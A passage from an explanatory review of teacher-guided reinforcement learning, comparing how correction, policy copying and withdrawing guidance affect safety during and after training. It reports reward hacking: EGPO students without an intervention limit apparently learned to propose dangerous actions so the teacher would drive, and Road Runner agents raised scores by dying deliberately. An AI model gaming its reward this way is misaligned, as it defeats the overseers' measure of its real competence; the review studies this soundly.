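The unshielded students were also a much weaker baseline than in Snake. Rewards were rare in these tasks, and a student acting at random seldom found them. In one task, it reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. In another, it crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded student could keep going until it reached the goal. Shielded students therefore discovered early what they were supposed to do, and some unshielded ones never did. In Snake, the unshielded student learned the game well, so there was less for a shield to improve.

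After the teacher was switched off, the students still had a program that tracked which states they might be in, so the low violation counts don't show how safe the students would be without any help.

Gradual withdrawal worked far better than sudden withdrawal, and Theorem 3.2 may explain why. If the shield is still active 95% of the time, the student makes its first mistakes close to states it knows, and can correct them before it has to act without the shield. After a sudden switch-off, it can reach unfamiliar states immediately. A slow enough withdrawal would keep violations during learning low even if the student learned nothing, so the 5 violations after learning are better evidence of what it learned than the 27 during learning.

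### EGPO without its guardian

EGPO, the driving method that overrides actions its teacher would be unlikely to choose, gives the most encouraging results for correction. Peng and colleagues trained students on 100 scenes in a simulator that generates roads, traffic and obstacles. Each student drove for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times. They then switched off the teacher and tested the students on 50 different scenes. Each collision with a vehicle, traffic cone or warning triangle added 1 to the cost.

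The experiments compared EGPO with ordinary algorithms that subtract a penalty for crashes from the reward, and with algorithms that try to keep the cost within a limit. One of the latter, SAC-Lagrangian, adjusts the weight of the cost automatically during training.

| Driver, tested without a guardian | Cost per drive | Share of drives that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 0.56 | 0.85 |
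| SAC-Lagrangian | 2.21 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| CPO, another method with a cost limit | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| SAC with a deduction for crashes | 8.68 | 0.68 |
| PPO with a deduction for crashes | 3.93 | 0.41 |
| The teacher itself | 1.26 | 0.86 |

Without the teacher, the EGPO students had about a quarter of the safety cost of the SAC-Lagrangian students and completed more drives. They were safer even though their reward contained no deduction for crashes and they had learned about danger only through the teacher.

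The comparison leaves out the teacher's own training, so accidents during that training don't count against EGPO. Peng and colleagues trained the teacher for a long time on large amounts of data, with a doubled crash penalty and extra penalties for dangerous actions. The omission doesn't matter if a good teacher already exists, but otherwise someone has to train one first.

Besides correcting the student's actions, EGPO limits the number of interventions per drive, to 20 in these experiments, and applies an adjustable penalty to keep the student near this limit. When Peng and colleagues removed the limit and its penalty, the students drove straight towards the edge of the road, the teacher took over almost constantly, and no student completed a drive in the unaided test.

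Peng and colleagues attribute this to the student learning to exploit the teacher. Suppose a student earns 0.8 points per step when it drives and 1 point when the teacher drives. Over 400 steps, the student earns 320 points by driving. If it proposes a dangerous action at every step, the teacher drives the whole way and the student earns 400. A penalty of 0.3 points per intervention reduces this to 280, so the student does better by driving. In this example, any penalty above 0.2 would be enough.

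The failure alone doesn't prove that the student found such a strategy. A student might also drive off the road because its bad proposals never had consequences in training. In both cases the teacher's good driving hides the student's bad driving, and the limit on interventions removes the problem.

These students had a cost of 1.00 per drive, less than half of SAC-Lagrangian's, because their drives ended almost as soon as they began. They earned only about a tenth of the reward that normal EGPO students did, and most of that reward is for distance covered. Per unit of reward, their cost was about 18 times that of normal EGPO students. Ranking by cost per drive alone would place these students above most of the alternatives, even though they couldn't drive at all.

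Another experiment kept the limit and removed the driving reward. Peng and colleagues say the only feedback left was whether the teacher had intervened. These students had a cost of 0.43 and reached the destination in 79% of drives. That cost is slightly lower than the full method's, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers don't mention removing the extra term EGPO uses to favour the teacher's actions, so the students probably still had that help. Even so, they learned to drive fairly safely without a driving reward, which suggests that much of what EGPO students learn comes from avoiding interventions.

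The results also depended on what triggered the teacher to intervene. When the teacher intervened only if the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, the cost rose to 0.91 and the success rate fell to 57%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of writing rules for every dangerous situation. A student that learns by avoiding interventions can learn only about the dangers that trigger them.

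In a small trial on a single map, a person took the teacher's place. The results separate the two kinds of safety particularly well.

| Student | Training steps | Total cost during training | Unaided cost per drive | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO with a human teacher | 15,000 | 6.14 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 185,000 | 452.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The guided student caused about 74 times less damage during training. Roughly a factor of 12 came from its shorter training and a factor of 6 from fewer collisions per step. Once both students drove alone, the unguided one was at least as safe. It caused half as much damage, though the guided student's results varied too much for that difference to mean much. The human teacher prevented most of the roughly 450 accidents that an unguided student has in training, but did not produce a safer driver than unguided training did.

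### Correction as guidance alone

EGPO's good results don't come from guidance alone, because the student's own objective included a limit on interventions. When EGPO was run without that limit, the student failed every drive, even though it had a competent teacher, the ordinary driving reward and a term favouring the teacher's actions. That was a test of guidance alone, and so was the Snake student trained with a shield and no penalty. The Snake student received the same reward as the unshielded student, including the deduction for losing, and did worse on its own.

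Carr and colleagues' method is the exception. It adds no penalty for blocked actions, so it fits the definition, but its students still ended up safer than unguided ones. The ledge example shows how this can happen. Suppose the program records whatever return follows the shortcut. The shortcut then keeps its false value of 1 only if the teacher blocks every attempt. If the teacher blocks 90% of attempts, the average return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1, and the student learns to avoid the shortcut. Even if the teacher misses only 1% of attempts, the average is −0.01, which is still below the safe action's 1.

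But the average changes only after the student has fallen. Guidance alone can teach a student about a danger only if some of the student's mistakes have consequences before training ends. In a simulator, falls do no real damage, so gradually withdrawing the teacher seems well worth trying there. On a real mountain path, if the teacher never lets the student fall, either the teacher has to stay or the student's objective has to include some other sign of danger, such as a cost or a penalty for needing help.

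## Does copying the teacher's policy leave a more lasting safety gain?

Copying the teacher's policy can leave a more lasting safety gain if the student stops learning afterwards. In the 2021 driving experiments with EGPO, students that only copied the teacher had the fewest collisions when they drove alone, although they drove at about half the usual speed and often failed to arrive. In other tasks, copies of safe teachers were not safe at all. A student that keeps learning from reward can also lose the cautious behavior it copied. Yang and colleagues' method, SaGui, produced students that stayed safe without the teacher, but it combines copying with a cost limit, so it is hard to tell how much the copying contributed.

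### How further training erases caution

Catastrophic forgetting, which affected the Pong students, can also erase caution copied from a teacher, because a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations. Suppose a student chooses its speed by adding two numbers, a base speed of 80 km/h and an adjustment of −40 on ice. It learned both by copying a teacher that drove at 80 on dry roads and 40 on ice. The student then trains on reward all summer, without driving on ice, and its base speed rises to 100 because driving faster earns more reward. The adjustment for ice hasn't changed, so the student will now drive at 60 on ice, where its braking distance is 2.25 times what it was at 40.

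In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues found this kind of forgetting in two video games and a simulated robot task. They measured task success, not safety, but cautious behavior is stored in the same networks and should be just as easy to lose.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a student first learned to play from Room 7 onwards and then had to play the whole game. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably while it practised the earlier rooms, and only partly recovered after it reached Room 7 again, at about 20 million steps. In a robot task with four stages, the student already knew the last two and had to learn the first two. After 100,000 steps of training, it still gave high probability to some of the right actions in the final stage, but its success rate there had fallen to zero. A safety routine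 with several steps could presumably fail in the same way, since forgetting one step may be enough to break it.

A slightly imperfect copy can cause the same problem, as happened in NetHack, a dungeon game. The student had learned to copy a hand-written program from 115 billion steps of its play, but it rarely got past the first level. Further training therefore took place mostly on that level, and the student's skills for deeper levels deteriorated. One of these skills was solving a box-pushing puzzle that gives no reward at first but unlocks valuable equipment later. The student abandoned the puzzle for actions that brought reward sooner. Caution has the same weakness, because slowing down reduces reward every time and prevents an accident only occasionally.

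The two main remedies protect different states. One is to keep records of the teacher's actions and continue imitating them during the new training. In the driving example, rehearsing the teacher's winter records would move the ice adjustment from −40 to −60 and bring the speed on ice back to 40. The other is Kickstarting's loss, which compares student and teacher in the states the student visits. In summer, it would hold down the speed on dry roads but wouldn't train the student on ice.

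Both remedies worked in some of Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments. Kickstarting's loss did best in NetHack, where it raised the score from about 5,000 to over 10,000 points, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it. Kickstarting's loss failed completely in the other two settings, because it made the student imitate a policy that had never learned the early stages. Rehearsal worked there, and the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time. For safety, though, rehearsal requires records of dangerous situations, which a good teacher seldom gets into.

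A misleading value function can damage the student's policy even in states the student keeps visiting. The Jump-Start experiments showed that a randomly initialised critic can ruin a reasonable policy. Keeping the old critic doesn't solve the problem if the task has changed, because its estimates are based on the old reward. Yang and colleagues found that, among students that had practised exploring safely before they received a goal, those that also kept their old reward estimates had particular difficulty adapting.

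### Accidents while a copied policy improves

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training on recorded data first to avoid random exploration but warns that this "is not a loophole around safety". Once the student starts collecting new data, it needs the same protection as any other system that acts in the world.

Recent measurements support the warning. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms in three stages. The arms first copied demonstrations, then improved using recorded data, and then kept learning by acting. The researchers counted the episodes with failures that a person would have to fix, such as knocking over a fragile vase or pushing an object out of reach. Their method, FARL, adds action-level protection. A learned model predicts the next few steps, and a recovery policy takes over if the model predicts a failure.

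In four simulated tasks, FARL reduced failed episodes by 43.6% on average compared with the same training without protection. Even so, between 879 and 3,393 episodes failed in each task over a million steps. On a real robot arm, with 50 training episodes per task, FARL reduced failures by 73.1%. All of these figures measure safety during training.

The unprotected robots started with a working copied policy and still failed often, so copying clearly didn't make later exploration safe. But forgetting may not have been the cause. In simulation, the robots had only 20 medium-quality demonstrations per task, so many failures may have come from an imperfect copy or from random exploration. To separate these causes, researchers would have to count the copied policy's failures before any further training, with exploration switched off.

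Li and colleagues tested three algorithms that enforce a cost limit, which might be expected to preserve caution. All three started from the same copied policy, and the students lost most of their skill. In a puck-pushing task, they ended with returns between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for FARL. The suggested reason is that the new objective moved the students away from the states where their copied skills worked. The comparison covers only returns, so it doesn't show whether these students were safer than FARL's.

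### SaGui: copying that responds to danger

In SaGui, published in 2023, the teacher is a "guide" that has already learned in a simulator to explore within a cost limit. The guide has no sensor for the goal of the student's task, so the program hides that part of the observation from it. Yang and colleagues prove that the guide keeps the same expected cost in the new task if the hidden information doesn't affect safety. The proof doesn't cover tasks in which the dangers have changed.

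With a *control switch*, the student starts every run, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe step and keeps control until the run ends. This can't prevent the first violation, but it can prevent a long series of them. A simpler version, *linear decay*, gives the guide most of the control at first and reduces its share on a fixed schedule.

The student also imitates the guide. Leaving out a term that encourages varied behaviour, it tries to maximise the sum of:

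$$r_t+\beta\,\log\pi^{E}(a_t\mid s_t)-\beta\,c_t$$

Here π^E is the guide's policy, and β is the self-adjusting weight on cost used in constrained training. When the student is unsafe, β rises, which increases the penalties for both violations and departing from the guide.

Suppose a student is next to a hazard. The guide would turn away with probability 0.5 and drive on with probability 0.01, and driving on leads to one unsafe step. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 3.9. With β = 2, the penalty for driving on is therefore 7.8 points for departing from the guide plus 2 for the violation, which outweighs the 3 points gained from a shortcut. With β = 0.1, the total penalty is about 0.5, so the student takes the shortcut. If it does this often enough to exceed its safety limit, β rises again, whereas kickstarting's weight goes to zero permanently.

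Yang and colleagues tested SaGui on three simulated navigation tasks, repeating each experiment ten times. Each unsafe step counted as one violation, and runs lasted up to 1,000 steps.

| Task | Robot and surroundings | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Static | A simple robot and one hazard, with everything in a fixed place | 5 |
| Semi-Dynamic | A car, four hazards and four vases, with a goal that moves between runs | 8 |
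| Dynamic | A simple robot, eight hazards and a vase, with everything moving between runs | 25 |

They report costs as curves against these limits. During training, SaGui with the control switch kept its average cost within the limit in all three tasks. After each round of training, they also tested the student alone for 100 runs. Only SaGui with the control switch produced students that became both safe and successful in every task. The standard for "safe" is fairly lenient, since a student in Dynamic could average 25 unsafe steps per run and still meet it. Linear decay did worse in Semi-Dynamic and Dynamic, probably because the student got too little practice acting alone early on.

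Two other groups started as copies of policies that had already practised safe exploration, and had no guide after that. They were generally no safer than students that started from scratch, either during training or when acting alone, and some were worse. The one clear exception was CPO, an algorithm with a cost limit, in Static. Overall, these results are the most direct evidence here against the idea that copying a policy makes a student safer in the long term. The evidence is stronger because these students also had a cost limit to help them stay safe.

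Yang and colleagues also removed or changed parts of SaGui in the Static task.

| Version | Training-time safety | Result when the student acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Guide takes over after a violation, student imitates it | Within the limit | Safe and successful |
| Guide always acts, student imitates it | Within the limit | No safe, high-performing policy |
| Student always acts, but still imitates the guide | Over the limit early in training | Safe in the end |
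| Shared control, with a fixed or steadily falling imitation weight | Within the limit | Slower to perform well |

Shared control kept the student safe during early training, but the student didn't need it to become safe on its own, because a student that always acted for itself also ended up safe. Practice was necessary, since a student that only watched the guide did not learn the task safely.

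These comparisons don't show that imitation made the students safe, because every version kept some imitation. In Static, even unguided students trained with a cost limit eventually became safe. SaGui's students also became safe in Dynamic, where unguided students with a cost limit never did, so the guide made a lasting difference there. But the experiments that separate control from imitation took place in Static, so they don't show which of the two mattered in Dynamic.

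Yang and colleagues credit imitation for the lasting safety gain, partly because students trained with EGPO remained unsafe without the teacher in their tests. This is weak evidence, because they ran EGPO without its penalty for interventions, and Peng and colleagues had already found that EGPO fails without that penalty. EGPO's teacher knew the target task, but this advantage doesn't make up for the missing penalty.

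### Copies of safe teachers that were not safe

Another 2023 method, Guided Online Distillation (GOLD), shows more clearly what pure copies inherit. Li and colleagues, a different group, used a large network trained on recorded runs as the teacher in a Jump-Start schedule. Despite the method's name, the student learned from reward and cost instead of matching the teacher's actions, so GOLD tests a gradual handover more than copying.

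The recordings for eight simulated navigation tasks came from trained programs that met the safety requirements, but the networks that copied them behaved less safely. In all eight, the plain clone and the large network had higher costs than every student that had learned by acting. The table shows three of these tasks and a driving test based on recorded traffic from Waymo, a self-driving car company.

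| Task | Cost of plain clone | Cost of large network, the teacher | Cost of unguided student | Cost of GOLD student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 41.4 | 40.4 | 17.5 | 3.2 |
| Point-Goal | 16.7 | 15.2 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| Car-Goal | 53.4 | 49.9 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Waymo driving | 1.14 | 1.25 | 2.57 | 1.15 |

The unguided students in the table used the same learning algorithm as GOLD's students and the same cost in their reward. The finished GOLD policies had lower costs in all eight navigation tasks, so the teacher did help. But they can't have copied their safety from the teacher, whose cost in Car-Circle was more than twelve times the student's. More likely, the teacher led the student to useful parts of the task, where the student learned from its own violations.

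The benefit was smaller when Li and colleagues used an algorithm that enforces a cost limit directly. Guidance still reduced costs in seven of the eight tasks, though often only slightly, and it increased them from 8.5 to 11.5 in Point-Goal.

In the Waymo scenes, GOLD's students reached the destination in 73% of drives, compared with 53% for the plain clone and 54% for the teacher. All three had about the same costs, and individual results varied far too much for differences of 0.1 to matter.

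### Fewer collisions at half the speed

The driving tests in the EGPO paper gave the opposite result for cloning. Peng and colleagues recorded 250,000 steps of their teacher's driving and used them to train four kinds of student. Two kinds learned without driving. One used behaviour cloning, and the other used *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which also uses the recorded rewards and is designed to give low value estimates to unfamiliar actions. The other two kinds drove during training. One used DAgger, and the other used *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), in which a second network is trained to distinguish the student's behaviour from the teacher's, and the student earns reward when the network mistakes its behaviour for the teacher's.

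All of these results come from drives without a teacher, so they measure unaided safety.

| Driver | Cost per drive | Share of drives that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| CQL | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| DAgger | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GAIL | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| EGPO | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| The teacher | 1.26 | 0.86 |

The clones' safety cost was less than a quarter of EGPO's and about a tenth of the teacher's. They averaged 15.05 km/h, compared with 27.52 km/h for EGPO, and Peng and colleagues attribute their low cost to this conservative driving.

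Having few collisions means little when a car hardly moves, as with the EGPO students that had no limit on interventions. The clones, however, drove nearly as far as the other EGPO students, judging by their rewards. Most of the reward in these tests is for distance covered, with 20 points for arriving, and without the arrival bonus the clones earned about 94% as much per drive. They had about a quarter as many collisions per unit of distance.

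The clones were therefore safer by this measure, and driving slowly is a legitimate way to be safe. A car at 15 km/h also has only about 30% of the kinetic energy it has at 27.5 km/h. But the clones failed to arrive in 43% of drives. Their average cost of 0.13 means that at most 13% of drives included a collision, so in at least 30% the car failed to arrive without having collided. A delivery company could hardly use such a car, and on a real road it might endanger the traffic behind it.

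One could limit EGPO's car to 15 km/h and count its collisions again to find out whether the clones had learned anything about danger beyond driving slowly. If its safety cost fell to the clones' level, speed would explain the difference. One could also train the clones further on reward and test them again. Slow driving would probably be among the first habits they lost, because the reward is for progress. Peng and colleagues tested the clones without further training, so the clones' low cost is evidence about a student that has stopped learning.

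CQL may be the most useful of the four. Its cost was less than half of EGPO's, though that difference is about as large as the variation between runs, and it reached the destination more often than the other students trained on recordings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar trade-off in a network-control example, in which cloning is very safe but can't improve, while a method that adds reward to cloning can reach slightly better performance but is slightly less safe.

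The clones also needed plenty of data to do well. In the small trial with a human teacher, a clone trained on 15,000 steps of human driving had a cost of 0.99 and never reached the destination. EGPO produced a good driver in the same number of steps, and the person drove only a small part of them. This suggests that a person's time is better spent correcting a student's mistakes than demonstrating.

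### Correction and copying compared

The comparison below treats the two levels separately, although many methods combine them.

| | Correcting single actions | Copying the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training-time safety | Good while the teacher recognises danger in time and can recover from it | No accidents by the student while it learns from recordings, but little protection once it explores |
| Unaided safety | Poor for Snake students shielded to the end of training, good for EGPO with its limit on interventions | Few collisions for the slow driving clones, high costs for the navigation clones, and a risk of forgetting during later training |
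| Ceiling | The student can outperform the teacher, but only with actions that the trigger allows | A pure copy has no incentive to outperform the teacher, and a student that also learns from reward may lose its caution |
| Data needs | A teacher on call throughout training, possibly for few actions | Many recordings, which can serve several students, or a teacher to label the student's own states |

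None of the experiments described here is a controlled comparison of the two levels. Peng and colleagues used the same teacher for their clones and EGPO students, but only the EGPO students had a driving reward, a penalty for interventions and practice in the environment. Yang and colleagues compared SaGui with a version of EGPO that lacked the intervention penalty, and the two methods had different teachers. Li and colleagues included a cost in the objective for their GOLD students but not for their clones.

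A controlled test would need four groups of otherwise identical students. One group would learn without a teacher, one with corrections, one by copying and one with both. The three guided groups would share a teacher and receive the same number of its actions. Researchers would test every student without the teacher, then let it continue learning alone and test it again to see how much of any safety gain lasts.

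## Does guidance improve the final result or only speed up the start?

Guidance can improve the final result, mainly on tasks where a student learning alone rarely finds any reward. On easier tasks it mostly saves time, and if the teacher never stops guiding, the student can end up worse than if it had learned alone. Almost all of the evidence is about reward or task success, so it doesn't directly show whether guidance made training or the finished student safer.

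Suppose a guided student scores 90 after 20 million steps, while an unguided one scores 0. A learning curve that stops there can't show whether guidance improved the final result or only sped up learning. If the unguided student would reach 90 after 30 million steps, guidance only made learning faster. If it would level off at 60, guidance raised the final score. If it would still score 0 after a billion steps, guidance let the student learn a task it couldn't learn alone.

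### A teacher with a learned share of control

The October 2026 method by Affinita and colleagues withdraws the teacher during training. The teacher and student take turns in blocks of 100 steps in simulated robot tasks and 30 steps in grid puzzles. A random draw at the start of each block decides which of them has control. The teacher's *share*, its chance of getting a block, starts at one half.

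The program then compares how well the two perform. A block's *advantage* is how much better it went than the critic expected. Leaving out discounting, this is the reward earned during the block, plus the estimated value of the state at the end, minus the estimated value of the state at the start. Slightly simplified, the share changes in proportion to:

$$\bar A_{\text{teacher}}-\bar A_{\text{student}}-c\,\sigma$$

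The first two terms are the average advantages of the teacher's blocks and the student's blocks. σ is the standard deviation of all block advantages, and c is a penalty for using the teacher, normally 0.3.

If σ is 10, the penalty is 3 points. When the teacher's blocks average 3 points above expectation and the student's average 1 point below, the teacher leads by 4 points and its share rises. If the lead shrinks to 2 points, the teacher's share falls, even though it is still slightly better than the student.

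The random draw ignores the current state, so the teacher and student start their blocks from the same mix of situations, and the teacher can't appear better just because it was given easier ones. Switching at every step would make the comparison useless, because the outcome of a single action depends mostly on the actions that follow. Very long blocks show the difference more clearly, but each batch of data contains fewer of them. The best compromise was a block length of roughly 75 to 300 steps.

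Once a student matches the teacher by imitating it, the difference in their performance is zero, so without a penalty for using the teacher, the teacher's share would stop changing. When Affinita and colleagues set the penalty to zero, the teacher still had a share at the end of training in 13 of the 25 robot tasks, which held performance at the teacher's level. With a penalty ten times the normal one, the teacher stopped taking part after 0.6 million steps on average, too early to help much.

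Like TGRL's, the comparison uses reward alone, so a careful but slower teacher can lose its influence.

### Results on 34 tasks

Affinita and colleagues tested the method on 25 robot tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, and 9 grid puzzles in which rewards are rare. Every student trained for 20 million steps, with five runs per task, and then acted alone. The teachers were deliberately mediocre, averaging 60% of the best final return in the robot tasks and 73% in the puzzles.

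The table shows how long students took to reach a target return, set at 75% of the best final return any method achieved on the same task. It also shows the students' final return as a fraction of that best return.

| Method | Robot tasks: median steps to target | Robot tasks: final return | Puzzles: median steps to target | Puzzles: final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned share | 4.8 million | 0.96 | 7.8 million | 0.96 |
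| Jump-Start | 5.6 million | 0.91 | 7.9 million | 0.84 |
| Cloning, then PPO | 6.1 million | 0.90 | 4.3 million | 0.65 |
| Kickstarting | 9.1 million | 0.79 | 16.7 million | 0.78 |
| PPO without a teacher | 10.1 million | 0.78 | Not reached | 0.34 |

The robot averages combine tasks where guidance saved time with tasks where it made a large difference to the final result. In 14 of the 25 tasks, students with the learned share ended no more than 5% above the unguided students, and sometimes below them. They still reached the target sooner in 11 of those 14. In one walking task, they reached it in 1.5 million steps instead of 4.4 million, but the final returns were 961 and 962.

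In the other 11 tasks, the guided students ended more than 5% higher. The largest gap was in the pendulum swing-up task, where the guided students earned 828 and the unguided students earned 63. Some of these gaps might have closed with more training. In a hopping task, the unguided students first reached the target after 19.7 million steps, so they were probably still improving when the experiment stopped.

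The puzzles are better evidence that guidance can help a student learn a task it might not learn alone. Unguided students reached the target in only three of the nine puzzles. In three others, they ended with a return of zero, while guided students ended between 0.90 and 0.98, well above their teachers in two of the three. A student that has found no reward in 20 million steps has hardly anything to learn from, so more of the same training might not have helped.

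As in the EGPO experiments, these figures leave out the teacher's own training, and the teachers for the robot tasks were themselves trained policies.

### Finding the first reward

Language models have the same difficulty with rare rewards. Many learn with *GRPO*, an algorithm that has the student attempt a task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the student learns nothing from them. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) calls this the "learning cliff". With eight attempts per group, a student that succeeds 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 92% of groups. If a teacher raises its success rate to 30%, that figure falls to 6%, which is why guided students often improve so quickly at first.

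*Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three simulated control tasks. The student could observe only its own recent actions and rewards, while the teacher had the normal observations. Training penalized the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions. Compared with the same student trained without a teacher, guidance helped a little in moving a point to a target and balancing a pole, but much more in car racing.

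In the two easier tasks, even an unskilled student earns some reward. In the racing task, leaving the track ends the run, so the student must stay on it long enough to collect rewards it can learn from. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had only three training runs per task, and the tasks differ in more than difficulty. The experiment also compared rewards, not how often the car left the track, so it doesn't measure safety during training or when the student drives without the teacher.

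Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, looked for the point where a student gets stuck. Their method, ActGuide-RL, trains language models to answer questions by searching the web. The teacher's help is a plan that lists the searches and page visits a stronger model used to find the answer. They had a student follow the plan for part of a task, then took the plan away and gave the student 32 attempts to finish. On harder tasks, every attempt failed unless the plan had already taken the student past a particular stretch. Beyond that stretch some attempts succeeded, which means the student could do the rest of the task but couldn't reach it without the plan.

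During training, the student first makes eight attempts without the plan. If all of them fail, the program looks for the shortest opening part of the plan that leads to success. Using the shortest part limits how far the guided attempts differ from what the student would do alone.

The student won't have a plan after training, so practice with one isn't enough. Ji and colleagues therefore use the guided attempts to train the student to act without the plan. They weight each piece of text in an attempt by the probability that the student would have written it without the plan, divided by the probability with the plan. If the plan raised the probability of a search term from 0.1 to 0.5, the weight is 0.2. A successful attempt then makes the student more likely to use that search term without the plan.

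The table shows what this transfer step contributed for a model with 4 billion parameters. It gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without a plan on each of three sets of web-search questions.

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Plans, without the transfer step | 22.3 | 21.8 | 21.0 |
| Plans, with the transfer step | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 |

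Without the transfer step, the student kept less than half of the gain on two test sets and none of it on GAIA. It scored below the reward-only student there, but by only three questions out of 103.

Results in mathematics provide more evidence that guidance can help students solve problems they otherwise couldn't. In *POPE* (2026), students practised hard problems with the opening of a correct solution provided. They solved 10% more problems from a hard training set than students trained in the standard way, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gave students hints and gradually withdrew them. Their lead over students trained without hints narrowed as both got more attempts per problem, but it didn't disappear. So part of the lead came from finding, in fewer attempts, answers that the other students could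 also find. The rest may reflect problems that the other students couldn't solve at all.

### When the teacher becomes a ceiling

Imitation becomes harmful when the student starts finding better solutions than its teacher. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that if the student finds a correct answer the teacher would be unlikely to give, pulling the student towards the teacher makes that answer less likely next time. A student that is still much worse than its teacher rarely has this problem, so the harm appears late in training.

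Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect of guidance changes as the student improves in *Guide, Then Let Go*. They saved a language model at eight stages of learning household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. From each stage, they continued training for 15 steps, once with a teacher and once without. When the teacher's success rate was 41.3 percentage points above the student's, guidance added 14.1 points. When the teacher led by 9.6 points, guidance added 2.2. Once the student was 9.9 points ahead, guidance subtracted 20.8 points.

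Their own method reduces the weight on imitation as the student catches up:

$$w=\max\Big(1-\frac{\text{student's recent success rate}}{\text{teacher's success rate}},\;0\Big)$$

If the teacher succeeds 60% of the time, the weight is 0.75 when the student succeeds 15% of the time and 0.25 when it succeeds 45% of the time. Once the student reaches 60%, the teacher's guidance stops permanently and training continues on reward alone.

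The main experiments added online shopping and school science tasks. The teachers were smaller models than the students but had already trained on the tasks. The table gives average success rates in percent after 150 updates, with every student acting alone.

| Teacher and student size, in parameters | Teacher | Student, reward only | Student, teacher never withdrawn | Student, teacher withdrawn |
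|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion and 7 billion | 40.9 | 53.0 | 39.1 | 64.8 |
| 1.5 billion and 14 billion | 40.9 | 61.9 | 40.9 | 66.3 |
| 3 billion and 7 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 64.7 |

Students that kept their teacher throughout training ended within 2 points of the teacher's success rate. The largest student could reach 62% without a teacher, but with a permanent one it ended at 41%, the same rate as the teacher. When guidance stopped early enough, all three students did better than with reward alone.

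The learning curves for the 3-billion-parameter teacher show how this happened. In all three environments, students with a permanent teacher improved quickly at first, then levelled off near the teacher's success rate, and students trained on reward alone eventually caught up with them. Students whose teacher was removed kept improving and surpassed the teacher.

How long the reward-only student takes to catch up depends on whether students are compared at equal compute or after equal numbers of updates. At equal compute, including the compute used to train the teacher, it was still behind on the science tasks during training, at 27.8% compared with 39.7%. In the final tests, after equal numbers of updates, it was slightly ahead.

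The evidence for withdrawing the teacher is stronger than the evidence for this particular rule. A fixed schedule that reduced the weight to zero over 20 updates did almost as well, averaging 68.3% against the rule's 69.7%. Schedules of 40, 60 and 80 updates gave 59.6%, 63.3% and 63.5%. There is no clear trend in these numbers. Each comes from repeated tests of a single trained student, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gaps.

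Experiments on logic puzzles in *Sequential Beats Joint* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) support withdrawing the teacher's guidance partway through training. The researchers trained students with imitation alone, reward alone, both together, or one after the other, for the same total number of steps. The teacher solved 59.9% of the puzzles on average. Students reached 49.4% with reward alone, 53.9% with imitation alone, and 80.6% with 60 steps of imitation followed by reward. The best method that used both signals throughout with fixed settings reached 62.8%.

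Imitation enabled the student to solve nearly all puzzles of one type, and further training on reward made it solve them reliably. In these puzzles, the student has to work out which people in a story always lie and which always tell the truth. After training on reward alone, it solved only 38.7% of them, even with 32 attempts at each. After imitation, it solved 99.4% with 32 attempts, but a single attempt was right only about half the time. Further training on reward raised single-attempt accuracy to 92.6%.

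The order mattered much less in mathematics, where the teacher scored 50.1% and the best student only 31.8%. The lead over the strongest alternatives was not statistically significant. This makes sense, since moving away from the teacher's guidance should help little if the student never gets close to the teacher's performance.

A student may be able to get past the ceiling without a separate stage that removes the teacher. *Residual Advantage* (2026) also found that training on imitation first and reward second beat training on a simple sum of the two. But its own method, which uses the teacher and the reward together in one stage, scored 0.86 points higher than the two-stage schedule on mathematics problems, with the same number of student answers.

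### What success implies about safety

A faster student may have fewer accidents during training because its training is shorter. In Affinita and colleagues' experiments, guided students reached the target 2.55 times as fast as unguided ones in the typical robot task. If both had accidents at the same rate per step, the guided students would have about 61% fewer before reaching the target. But the rate could be higher for guided students, because a teacher can bring a beginner into fast or difficult situations that it wouldn't reach alone.

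A student's success without its teacher is evidence of its safety only if an accident would make success impossible. This is true of Affinita and colleagues' Frozen Lake task, where the student must cross slippery ice and about a third of the cells are holes. Falling into a hole ends the run, and the only reward is for reaching the other side. The teacher follows the shortest path without allowing for slips, and it never gets across.

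With this teacher and the learned share, students reached the goal on their own in 98.5% of test runs, so they fell into a hole in at most 1.5%. This is a good result for unaided safety, and it came from guidance alone. The students learned to avoid the holes because they got no reward if they fell. They presumably fell many times during training, since the teacher couldn't cross safely either, but the number of falls wasn't reported.

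Comparing success rates would be misleading even here. Students without a teacher never reached the goal, but they may have fallen less often than the guided students because they never left the start.

When a task rewards dangerous behavior, better performance can mean more accidents. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment raised the score, so a teacher that helped a student earn points faster could also have helped it discover that trick sooner. The language-model experiments measure only whether the student completed its task or gave the right answer, so they don't show whether a shopping agent that gets better at finding the right product also becomes more careful with the customer's money.

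## What happens when the teacher is mediocre or mistaken?

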